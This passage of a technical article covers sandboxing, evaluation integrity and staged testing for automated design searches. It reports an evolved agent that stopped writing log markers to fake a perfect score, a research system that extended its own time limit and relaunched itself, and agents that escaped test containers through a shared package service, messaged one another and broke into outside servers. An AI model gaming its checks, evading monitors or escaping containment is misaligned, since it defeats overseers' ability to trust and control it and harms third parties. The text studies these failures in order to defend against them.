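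The first agent did about equally well on both sets of Polyglot tasks, so the 50 tasks were not noticeably easier for it. Much of the drop from 38.0 to 30.7 probably comes from choosing the best of many agents by their scores on those 50 tasks, as in the optimizer's curse. The SWE-bench figure may be too high for the same reason, since it comes from a subset of tasks that the search also used.

Testing each agent on the benchmark its search didn't use gives cleaner evidence. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, about twice the first agent's rate. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, only slightly more than the first agent's 20.0 percent. So the search found some generally useful improvements, but most of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench didn't appear in the agent evolved on Polyglot.

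Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with limited network access and a strict time limit. (A time limit works only if the candidate can't edit it, and candidates could edit theirs in The AI Scientist, an earlier system from Sakana AI.) The agents could change only their own Python code, and the archive recorded every change for people to review. The researchers found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour. But none of these measures protects the score when a candidate's own code produces the evidence the score is based on.

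### The missing markers

Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal, which was to find agents that prevent their language model from making up tool calls. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without having called any tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

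To detect invented calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a log with no imitations. If there were none, it could earn up to 1 more if the model used tools in all its calls. The final score was the average over three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

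The search ran for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67 legitimately. Its lineage had improved the detection of invented calls and tried several ways of dealing with them, such as deleting them from the model's output. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. Its code no longer wrote the markers that the detector looked for, although the instructions said to leave them alone, so the detector counted no invented calls.

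The evaluator depended on working logging, but the candidate had permission to rewrite the logging code, so changing it didn't violate the sandbox's restrictions. A sound version would record tool calls in the harness, where the agent can't reach them, and treat a log without the expected records as a failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems include a similar safeguard, a component that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system.

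They had already hidden the detection functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of exploit was more frequent when the functions were visible, but they don't give the two rates. Hiding the functions didn't prevent the exploit, since an agent can remove the markers without knowing how the detector uses them. The recorded code change showed the exploit, but anyone who looked only at the scores would have chosen the wrong agent.

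### Exploit rates and acceptance rules

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often several language models exploit their tests, and found exploits in 0.6 percent of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, but R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning alone, while V3 also learned from written examples. The difference fits the idea that training on automatically scored tasks makes exploits more common, but the two models' training differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The rates also depend on which shortcuts the tasks offer, so they don't carry over directly to another harness or to newer models.

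Even a low exploit rate matters in a large search. If candidates were independent, a search would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one exploit after about 500 candidates at a rate of 0.6 percent, or after about 20 at 13.9 percent.

A search can also produce a misleading score when it cannot access the scorer or the tests. Suppose a search tries different versions of the software that surrounds a language model and controls how it works on a task, and tests every version on the same 30 tasks. After enough rounds, one version may solve all 30 and still do poorly on other tasks.

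The researchers attribute the problem to the rule that determines which changes are accepted, not to the sandbox. Protecting the scorer ensures that the score is calculated as intended, but not that a higher score reflects a general improvement. A rule that accepts any change that raises the score on a fixed set of tasks will accept changes that help only on those tasks as well as general improvements. Tighter isolation would not change the score, but testing on tasks not used in the search could show how much of the gain is general.

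## How a sandbox isolates a run, and where isolation has failed

A sandbox determines what a candidate program can read, damage or pass on while it runs, but it can't make the program's score meaningful. The sandbox consists of small restrictions, each of which blocks one way for the program to affect something outside itself.

### One candidate's run

For example, a program from the circle search should return the centres of two circles. The harness first creates a new environment from a fixed template, which contains only a programming language and a few libraries. No files or settings from earlier candidates remain, so they can't help the program or interfere with it.

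The environment contains no passwords, access keys or other credentials. The harness usually needs some, for example to call the language model that writes the candidates, and any program it starts can inherit them unless the harness withholds them. The candidate can read its input, which here is only the number of circles, but can't change it. The scoring code, the archive and the other candidates aren't in the environment, which is safer than storing them there and forbidding access.

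The harness then limits how much memory and disk space the candidate can use. It limits both processor time and elapsed time, because a program that is waiting uses almost no processor time. It also limits the number of processes, because a program that keeps launching copies of itself can otherwise outpace attempts to shut it down. When the candidate reaches a limit, the harness ends it and every process it has started.

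The candidate has no network connection, either to the internet or to other machines in the laboratory. Blocking only the internet would be weaker, because an internal service that the candidate can reach may have its own internet connection.

The sandbox leaves one channel open for the result. Two circles need four coordinates, which take up 32 bytes at the usual 8 bytes each. The harness rejects anything longer, reads what it receives as numbers and never runs it as code.

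Wider channels are harder to secure. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident includes a training example in which an agent had to recreate a software library. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and compare the outputs with its own. This connection was supposed to carry only inputs and outputs, but the agent found a flaw that gave it access to the library itself. It copied the library into its answer and earned a high reward, which made such behaviour more likely in later training.

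A separate process computes the radius from the four numbers after the circle program has ended, so the program can't interfere with the scoring. If the score is the program's speed, the harness has to time the run from outside, with its own clock.

Finally, the harness deletes the environment and keeps the program's code, its score and a log that the harness wrote itself. Deletion undoes the program's changes to the machine, but it doesn't reset the search. The archive still holds the code, and a descendant that inherits it will behave the same way. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps what it learned during the run.

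### Limits that the candidate can't edit

A limit does little if the candidate can change it. The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system for automated research, writes code for machine-learning experiments, runs it and drafts a paper about the results. When experiments ran past a two-hour limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched the system, and the number of processes kept growing until a person stepped in.

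Both events can be explained without assuming a wish to escape. The language model received a timeout error, and raising the time limit, which the system was able to edit, is one of the most direct ways to remove that error.

The fix is to run the timer in a separate process that starts before the candidate and has permission to terminate it. Even if the candidate rewrites its own code, including any time limit in it, the run still stops after two hours. The operating system can also cap the number of processes from outside the candidate.

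### What a candidate shares with its host

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use memory and start other programs. Types of isolation differ mainly in how much of the kernel a candidate shares with other programs on the same computer.

| Type of isolation | What the candidate shares with other work | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
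| Container | The host's kernel | Starts quickly and needs little extra memory | One flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine |
| User-space kernel | The host's kernel, but through far fewer kinds of request | Slows programs that make many requests, and some software won't run | A flaw in the substitute kernel, followed by one in the real kernel |
| Virtual machine | The processor, and the hypervisor that divides the computer | Memory for a second operating system, and usually a slower start | A flaw in the hypervisor or in the devices it simulates |
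| Separate computer | The local network and any shared storage | One computer for each run in progress, and the work of wiping it | A flaw in anything on the same network, or a change that survives wiping |
| Disconnected network | The people and storage devices that carry data in and out | Slow updates and transfers by hand | Mistakes about what to carry across, or physical leaks like the one that fed the radio circuit |

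A container is an ordinary group of processes that the kernel prevents from seeing the rest of the machine. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a container specialist, says "Containers don't contain" because kernel flaws let programs out. The post adds that a common remedy, giving a program administrator rights that count only inside its container, may make the problem worse.

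A user-space kernel is a program that sits between the candidate and the real kernel and handles most requests itself. A virtual machine isolates the candidate further by giving it a complete operating system with its own kernel. A flaw in that kernel exposes only the virtual machine, unless the candidate also exploits a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones.

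The total time spent starting sandboxes depends on how many candidates the search runs. Suppose a container starts in half a second and a full virtual machine in 30 seconds. For 5,000 candidates, the virtual machines add about 42 hours of machine time, which is tolerable when spread over a few computers. For a million candidates, they add 347 days, while containers add about six. Virtual machines designed to start quickly narrow this gap.

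A compromise is to start one virtual machine for each batch of candidates and run each candidate in its own container inside that machine. A candidate that escapes its container can affect the rest of its batch, but it would need a second flaw to reach the host. If the harness finds an escape, it should discard the whole batch's scores, because any of them may be wrong.

### Tools, host and network

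The table leaves out what a candidate can do inside its environment. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping into the host machine or damaging it. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can contact, including the internet.

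Strong isolation in one respect doesn't make up for weak isolation in another. A candidate in a strong virtual machine with an open internet connection can harm other systems without escaping, while one in a plain container with no connection can't do so unless it first breaks through the kernel.

Inspect, AISI's software for testing models, runs outside the sandbox, as does the language model. Inspect sends in each command the model requests, so those commands can't reach the model's own files or the test software. The results return to Inspect, and AISI warns that future agents might use this path to attack it. The toolkit offers containers for simple tests, a system for managing large groups of containers, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI leaves the choice to the people responsible for each test, since a more capable model or a more dangerous task calls for stronger isolation.

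Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is an extreme case of tooling isolation. Short programs copied themselves within a shared memory, with occasional random changes, and competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote them in an instruction set that existed only in a virtual computer, which was itself a program running on an ordinary machine. The instruction set had no command for opening a file or contacting a network. If a Tierra program had ended up on another computer, it would have been only data, because no real processor could execute it.

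The virtual computer protected the host very well. The remaining risk was a bug in the simulator, a small program compared with an operating system. But the candidate programs weren't fully isolated from one another. Each could write only to its own memory, yet it could read and run its neighbours' code. Parasites soon evolved that had lost their own copying code and used that of other programs. Ray welcomed this because he wanted to study evolution. In a search for good designs, it would make a candidate's score depend on which other candidates were running.

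Most design searches can't use Tierra's method as it stands, because a private instruction set has none of the mathematical libraries, compilers and file formats that practical programs use. Adding any of these gives candidates more power, but it also adds code that may contain flaws.

### Results without access to the scorer

Some searches require much more information than a score. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can improve the software that surrounds another language model and controls how it works on a task. Each candidate is a version of that software. The model making the improvements has to find out why a version failed, so it is given the full logs, the scores and even the expected answers from 160 tasks.

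Huang and colleagues control read and write access separately. The search can write only to the current candidate and a scratch area. When the candidate runs, it receives a read-only copy of its own code, a version of the task without answers or scoring fields, and an empty workspace. The scorers, the task list, the code that averages the results and the budget counters stay in fixed software outside the sandbox. That software limits each search to 20 evaluations, 1,000 steps and 48 hours.

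In one search, a faulty change crashed 159 of the 160 tasks, and the score fell to 0.3 out of 100. Because the candidate couldn't affect the software that ran it, the crash used up only one of the 20 evaluations, and the search continued.

The search reads the answers and writes the candidate's code, so it could still copy the answers into that code. No sandbox can prevent this without withholding the results from the search or stopping it from acting on them. Huang and colleagues therefore scan the code and the logs for leaked information. They also take the final score from 448 other tasks. They run these only after the search has ended and never feed the results back to it.

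Network access caused a second difficulty, because some of the tasks require finding information on the web and would be impossible without a connection. The software therefore scanned everything that came back from the web for known copies of the benchmark's answers, and gave a score of zero to any attempt that received one. It did not penalize requests that failed or that it blocked.

A scanner that looks for known patterns can miss an answer that has been reworded or encoded. Huang and colleagues therefore had an AI system read the complete logs of every search. It found only one model of the nine tested, MiniMax M3, that had evaded the scanner. They set the affected scores to zero and recalculated that model's result. This shows why a second check of a different kind is useful, but not how much the second check missed.

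### Layers and large numbers of runs

Even a very reliable sandbox is likely to fail somewhere in a large search. If each run independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a search with a million runs has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. Cutting that chance to 1 percent would require a failure rate of about one in 100 million per run. Such a rate is hard to confirm by testing, because a million test runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about three in a million.

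The usual answer is to add layers. If two layers each fail in one run out of 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together in one run out of a million. But something may also break all the layers at once. Let *c* be the probability of such a common cause and *q* the probability that a layer fails for its own reasons. With *n* layers, the probability that all of them fail is

$$P = c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

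Take *q* as one in 1,000 and *c* as one in 10,000:

| Layers | Expected failures in a million runs, no common cause | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 1,100 |
| 2 | 1 | about 101 |
| 3 | 0.001 | about 100 |

A third layer of isolation adds almost no protection if a single fault can defeat all three. Such shared weaknesses are easy to create by accident. Two nested containers share one kernel, so a flaw in it can defeat both. A firewall and a sandbox may take their settings from the same file, where one wrong line can disable both. A monitor that reads logs written by the candidate fails whenever the candidate can edit them.

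A two-step escape becomes far more likely if one run can complete the first step and leave behind something that later runs can use. Similarly, a search finds an exploit that needs two changes much sooner if it keeps the first. This is the main reason to delete everything between runs. A shared service that stores what earlier runs did can undo that protection.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

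The most serious failure so far involved such a service. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. For these tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to see the models' full ability. Each run had its own container without direct internet access, but the agents could install software through an internal package service, which had internet access so it could download packages.

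The service connected every run to the internet and to every other run, although the design assumed that agents could use it only to fetch software. Many of the runs used the same credential for it. Agents used the service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

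METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. In its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack.

The tasks themselves contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents seldom gave up on a task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around it.

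The attack didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the test's answer by cheating, but they continued because code they found online suggested that the scorer also checked how an agent had reached its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check. METR likewise concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. Rewards in the test can't explain the attack, but the agents may have learned this behaviour in training. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that some of this probing earned rewards.

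OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier:

| Date | Sign of trouble | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert reported unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
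| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of the package service | Staff shut the service down, rebuilt it and repaired a known flaw; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw | None until 19 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of the service's access rights | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked them to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July |

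The final phase had lasted 11 days when OpenAI noticed it. By then, 54 days had passed since agents first reached the internet through the service on 26 May. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

The early July repair fixed one flaw but relied on the same assumption. The rebuilt service still connected the runs to the internet and to each other, and agents found another way through it within two days. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages, but the models retained what they had learned while the messages were there.

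After 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from these environments, required a virtual machine for every run and at first blocked all outgoing connections. It also shut down the main model and others from the same family. Its longer-term design controls network access separately at the sandbox and in the surrounding computer cluster, and prevents a run from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI now says every security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls covering prevention, detection and response.

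OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but it didn't run on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had used this incident to improve the monitors, so the claim doesn't show how they would perform on a different one. The company now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

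### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that the earliest dated from April. The tests depended on the models' targets being part of the exercise, but the configuration didn't enforce this.

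At least three months passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes a halt to external cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training environments. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) treats these events as similar to OpenAI's, which makes it harder to blame the failures on one company's habits. But misconfigured tests are a simpler fault than a chain of previously unknown flaws, and checking before each test that the environment can't reach the internet would catch many misconfigurations.

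### A training run in September

OpenAI's next disclosed failure came after it tightened its security. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the failure to 20 September. An agent was training in an environment that should have had no internet access, but a gap in the restrictions let it contact an outside chatbot. Hindustan Times reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France.

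Detection worked much better than in July. A monitoring system raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes. But the designers had assumed that the training run would then stop automatically. It didn't, and more than two hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand.

The queries the newspaper describes were trivial, but an agent that found a more damaging use for the connection would have had the same two hours to use it. As with any safety layer, the only way to know that a stop mechanism works is to trigger it on purpose, on real training runs, before an emergency. The time taken to acknowledge an alert is a poor measure of response time, because the agent keeps working until the run ends.

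OpenAI paused all training with tools for its most capable models and said that it would not resume training the model involved.

### Training resumes

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the models now train without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new approach as an offline world surrounded by several layers of isolation.

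Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the environments. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, reached the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate, by exploiting configuration mistakes and previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI says it fixed the problems they found, and reports finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones whose use the monitors would notice. In the latter case, safety depends on how quickly somebody stops the run.

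On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the attack on Hugging Face was one of many cases.

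### Whether isolation can be enough

Security specialists disagree about what these failures mean. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regards the July incident as an ordinary failure of security practice. The agents were supposedly isolated, yet all of them could reach one component with network access, a kind of mistake security engineers have known about for decades. Browser designers assume that someone will eventually break their sandboxes, so they add more layers and monitoring to limit the damage. In Horatau's view, OpenAI didn't make that assumption, even though it was testing a model trained to find security flaws.

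Several details support his view. Nobody acted on the warnings of May and June. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it did not patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The September failure also began with a configuration error.

The opposing argument is that any useful connection lets agents reach flaws that nobody knows about yet. iximiuz Labs expects that agents will exploit everything that can be exploited, and that limited network access won't stay limited. OpenAI's account of what happened in July also supports this argument, since agents combined several flaws that the software's makers didn't know about and so couldn't have patched.

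While OpenAI was testing its new defences, a flaw turned up in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anybody realised it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. A laboratory that installed every official release promptly would still have been vulnerable until OpenAI reported the flaw.

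The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, blames the way companies train their models. If models keep improving, thezvi argues, "better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough", and developers will have to train models that don't attempt such things, which nobody yet knows how to do. In another post, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's new safeguards but objects that the company still sees containment as a practical engineering problem.

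Some evidence suggests that a model can make fewer attempts to compromise its surroundings even when isolation is imperfect. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model made such attempts during ExploitGym and found that the rate could drop by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If one run in 1,000 had included an attempt before, a million runs would include about ten attempts instead of 1,000. But this is OpenAI's own measurement of a best case, and tests of a model's full ability deliberately omit these safeguards.

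Much of the disagreement doesn't apply to searches that need no network connection. A circle program can run with one number as input and four as output, and a laboratory can copy any libraries into the sandbox beforehand. The program still shares some hardware and software with its host, so a flaw there could let it out, but it has no network service to attack. The chance that a candidate exploits such a flaw also depends on what wrote it. Random changes to a few coordinates will practically never produce a working attack on a kernel, but a language model trained on security tasks might.

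The disagreement is sharper for agents that need current information or outside services. An offline copy of the web removes the live connection, but it lacks anything published after it was made. If the task requires newer material, the sandbox has to stay connected, and the laboratory has to rely on filters, monitors and a quick way to stop the run.

Repeating the exercise in which OpenAI's agents tried to break out would help test the two views. If the failures came mainly from ordinary mistakes, agents should find fewer ways out after each round of repairs. If useful connections always leave unknown flaws within reach, stronger models should keep finding new ways out.

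## Testing designs in stages before they are used

A circle program can stay in its sandbox permanently because people only need its output, but a gait has to go onto a real robot, and a rule for scheduling jobs has to run in a working data centre. Staged testing makes the move out of the sandbox gradual. Each test is closer to real use and more expensive than the last, and a design must pass it before going on to the next.

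### From cheap checks to wider use

For a walking robot designed in simulation, the sequence might look like this:

| Stage | A design passes if | Everything stops if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Its file is valid and its size and weight are within limits | Nearly all designs pass or nearly all fail, which suggests a broken check | The harness, by fixed rules |
| Second simulator | It walks about as fast as in the first simulator | The two simulators disagree about most of the leading designs | An engineer who didn't write the first simulator |
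| Hardware at limited power | It walks on a tether, with capped motor current, without overheating | A cap or mechanical stop fails to work | The person responsible for the equipment |
| Supervised trial | It completes an agreed number of walks on ordinary floors | It does something that nobody present can explain | The trial's supervisor, though anyone may press the stop button |
| Wider use | Failures at the first few sites stay below an agreed rate | Failures exceed that rate | The operator, who can withdraw the robot |

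A design that fails a test goes no further, and testing continues on the others. The events in the third column are more serious because they cast doubt on the tests, the safety equipment or people's understanding of the design.

Running the fastest tests first saves a lot of time. Suppose the automatic checks take a second per design, the second simulator ten minutes and the hardware test two hours. If a search produces 10,000 designs, of which 1,000 reach the simulator and 100 reach the hardware, testing takes about 370 hours. Running all three tests on every design would take about 21,700 hours, or two and a half years.

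Some flaws are obvious to an expert but don't affect the score. Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which Marc Schoenauer used the echoes of controlled explosions to infer the structure of underground rock. The search found layouts that scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert saw chaotic piles of angular rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. Expert review is more expensive than automatic checks, but an expert can look briefly at the top few designs early in the sequence.

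### AlphaEvolve's tests

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that tests programs in a series of stages called an evaluation cascade. The user supplies groups of test cases of increasing difficulty, and a new program moves on to the next group only if it does well enough on all the earlier ones. Programs first run on a small scale to remove the ones that don't work, because a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing. A separate language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, and the system can discard programs that fall short.

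The cascade saves computing time, but its results determine which programs the search builds on. Novikov and colleagues therefore added tests, outside the search, of programs that Google wanted to use.

One of these programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, so a poor assignment wastes capacity. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for ranking the machines, and a simulator scored it on records of past workloads. The researchers then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search hadn't used. It beat the existing formula, so they introduced it in all of Google's data centres. Measurements there showed that it recovered 0.7 percent of computing resources on average.

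Novikov and colleagues don't mention a smaller trial before the formula was fully introduced. The risk was limited, though, because the formula only ranks machines that the scheduling system has already determined can run the job. A bad formula would waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory for it.

For a program that decides how to divide up large matrix multiplications, the researchers collected realistic input sizes from users, gave the search only half of them, and used the other half to test whether the result worked more generally. The resulting program made the multiplications 23 percent faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written. For another program, the harness compared every version with the original on random inputs during the search. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

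AlphaEvolve also proposed removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. The chip designers checked the change, and a tool used later in the design process independently found the same saving. This is good evidence that the change was correct, but it also means that the saving didn't depend on AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing these chips, and quotes the company's chief scientist on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation. The 2025 description is more modest, if it refers to the same circuit.

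### How many flawed designs get through

Suppose 1,000 flawed designs go through three stages of testing, each of which would catch 90 percent of them on its own. The first stage leaves 100, the second 10 and the third 1. As with layers of isolation, this holds only if the stages fail independently. If all the designs share a flaw that none of the stages can detect, all 1,000 pass.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 have a flaw that none of the stages can detect, and the stages work independently on the other 950. About 51 flawed designs then pass. Improving every stage to catch 99 percent of the detectable flaws would still leave about 50. Adding even one mediocre test that can detect the shared flaw would help more.

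The chance that a design which passes every test is sound also depends on how many sound designs entered. If ten sound designs entered along with the 1,000 flawed ones and all ten passed, independent stages would leave 11 designs, of which 1 is flawed. With the undetectable flaw, the stages would leave 61 designs, of which 51 are flawed, so a design that passed every test would probably be flawed.

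Testing stages can share a flaw without anyone noticing. For example, two simulators from different companies may use the same wrong figure for a robot's weight because the same engineer typed it into both. In that case, weighing the robot would help more than buying a third simulator.

The later stages usually involve repeated trials of a single design. If a robot fails in a fraction *p* of its walks, and the walks are independent, the chance that it completes 300 without failing is

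$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If the failure rate *p* is 1 percent, the chance of 300 walks without a failure is about 5 percent. So after 300 walks without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 walks. A single failure in 300 walks raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

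A rate just under 1 percent would still mean nearly 100 failures in 10,000 walks, which is a reason to start wider use at a few sites and keep counting failures. The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so 300 walks on a dry floor show very little about how the design would perform on a wet one.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory chose the design before the trials began. Suppose it tests 20 designs, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and keeps any that complete 300 walks without failing. Each design has about a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. To claim the 95 percent confidence for a design chosen this way, the laboratory has to test it on another 300 walks.

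### Why the last test should stay out of the search

When a test's results go back into the search, the test becomes part of the evaluator, and the search can find its flaws even if the only result it receives is pass or fail. Suppose a stage catches 90 percent of flawed designs, and the search responds to each rejection by submitting a new variant with the same kind of flaw. If each variant independently has a 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 22 variants passes is 90 percent, even though the stage is as accurate as before.

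When people's judgements guide a search, it can likewise favour designs that mislead them. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was trained to handle objects using the judgements of people watching on a screen. It learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. Training would not have favoured movements that misled the viewers if their judgements had been used only as a final check.

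The last stage should therefore be a held-out test, whose results never reach the search. Results can also reach the search indirectly, through changes the designers make. If a robot fails its final trial on gravel, for example, the designers might sensibly add gravel to the simulator. The gravel trial is then no longer held out, and the next design needs a new final test, perhaps on sand or wet leaves.

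*CVEvolve* shows how a held-out test can reveal the size of the problem. *CVEvolve* (2026) presents a system that searches for programs to process scientific data, and compares it with two others. For each system, the researchers picked the program with the lowest error on the data used during the search, then measured its error on held-out data:

| System | Error on data used in the search | Error on held-out data |
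|---|---|---|
| *CVEvolve* | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ERA | 0.46 | 0.50 |

All three programs did slightly worse on the held-out data, as expected after choosing the best of many, but their order stayed the same. Overfitting to the search data explains very little of the difference between the systems in this comparison. A flaw in the error measure itself would affect both columns alike, so detecting it takes a final test that measures success in a different way.

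### Crossing the reality gap

The reality gap, the difference between how a design behaves in simulation and in the world, often becomes visible at the first hardware test. Since hardware tests are slow and can break things, researchers have looked for ways to make simulated designs more likely to survive them.

One method adds noise to the simulation. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with three levels of noise: none, about as much as the real robot's sensors and motors produce, and twice that amount. The controllers transferred best to the real robot when the simulated noise matched the robot's own. Jakobi later extended the idea by randomly varying, between tests, every feature of a simulation that doesn't reliably match reality. A laboratory can similarly vary the temperature when it tests evolved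 circuits.

For example, suppose a robot using gait A covers 10 metres when the floor's friction is within 0.01 of 0.50, and falls over at once otherwise. Using gait B, it covers 6 metres at any friction between 0.3 and 0.7. Gait A scores higher in a simulator that always sets friction to 0.50. If the simulator picks a random value between 0.3 and 0.7 for each test, gait A succeeds only 5 percent of the time and averages half a metre, so gait B scores much higher.

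Adding noise to a simulator can't make up for something the simulator leaves out. Too much noise also rules out good designs. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents in a learned version of a game, using a temperature setting to control its randomness. Agents trained at the highest temperature survived for less time in the real game than those trained at a slightly lower one.

In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Koos, Mouret and Doncieux use a few tests on a real robot to learn where the simulator is wrong. During the search, their method occasionally runs a design on the robot and measures how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. It uses these measurements to train a model that predicts the difference for designs that have run only in simulation. The search then aims for both a high simulated score and a small predicted difference.

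Suppose the search has found three gaits. The first covers 10 metres in simulation, but the model predicts it will cover 8 metres less on the real robot. The second covers 7 metres with a predicted difference of 1 metre, and the third covers 6 metres with a predicted difference of 3. The search drops the third gait because the second is better on both measures. It keeps the other two, and the researchers can choose the second, which should cover about 6 metres in reality.

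Koos and colleagues tried this on navigation with a wheeled robot and walking with a four-legged one. In both cases they found controllers that worked well on the real robot after only about ten physical experiments. Lehman points out that a simulation stands in for reality much as a proxy stands in for the true goal, so methods that decide when an expensive real test is worthwhile could help with both problems. However, a learned model predicts the difference between simulation and reality, and it can be wrong about unfamiliar gaits. The real tests also guide the search, so the final test has to be one the search hasn't used.

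### Trying only designs that are probably safe

The transferability approach limits the number of physical tests, but any one of them could still break the robot. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015, tries to make every single test safe. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, a search method that fits a statistical model to past results and uses the model to choose the next test. For each untested design *x*, the model gives a prediction *μ(x)* of some safety measure and a standard deviation *σ(x)* that expresses its uncertainty. SafeOpt tries the design only if

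$$\mu_t(x)-\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\;\ge\;h$$

where *t* counts the tests, *h* is the lowest acceptable value and *β* sets how cautious the rule is. The left-hand side is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true safety measure is very likely to exceed.

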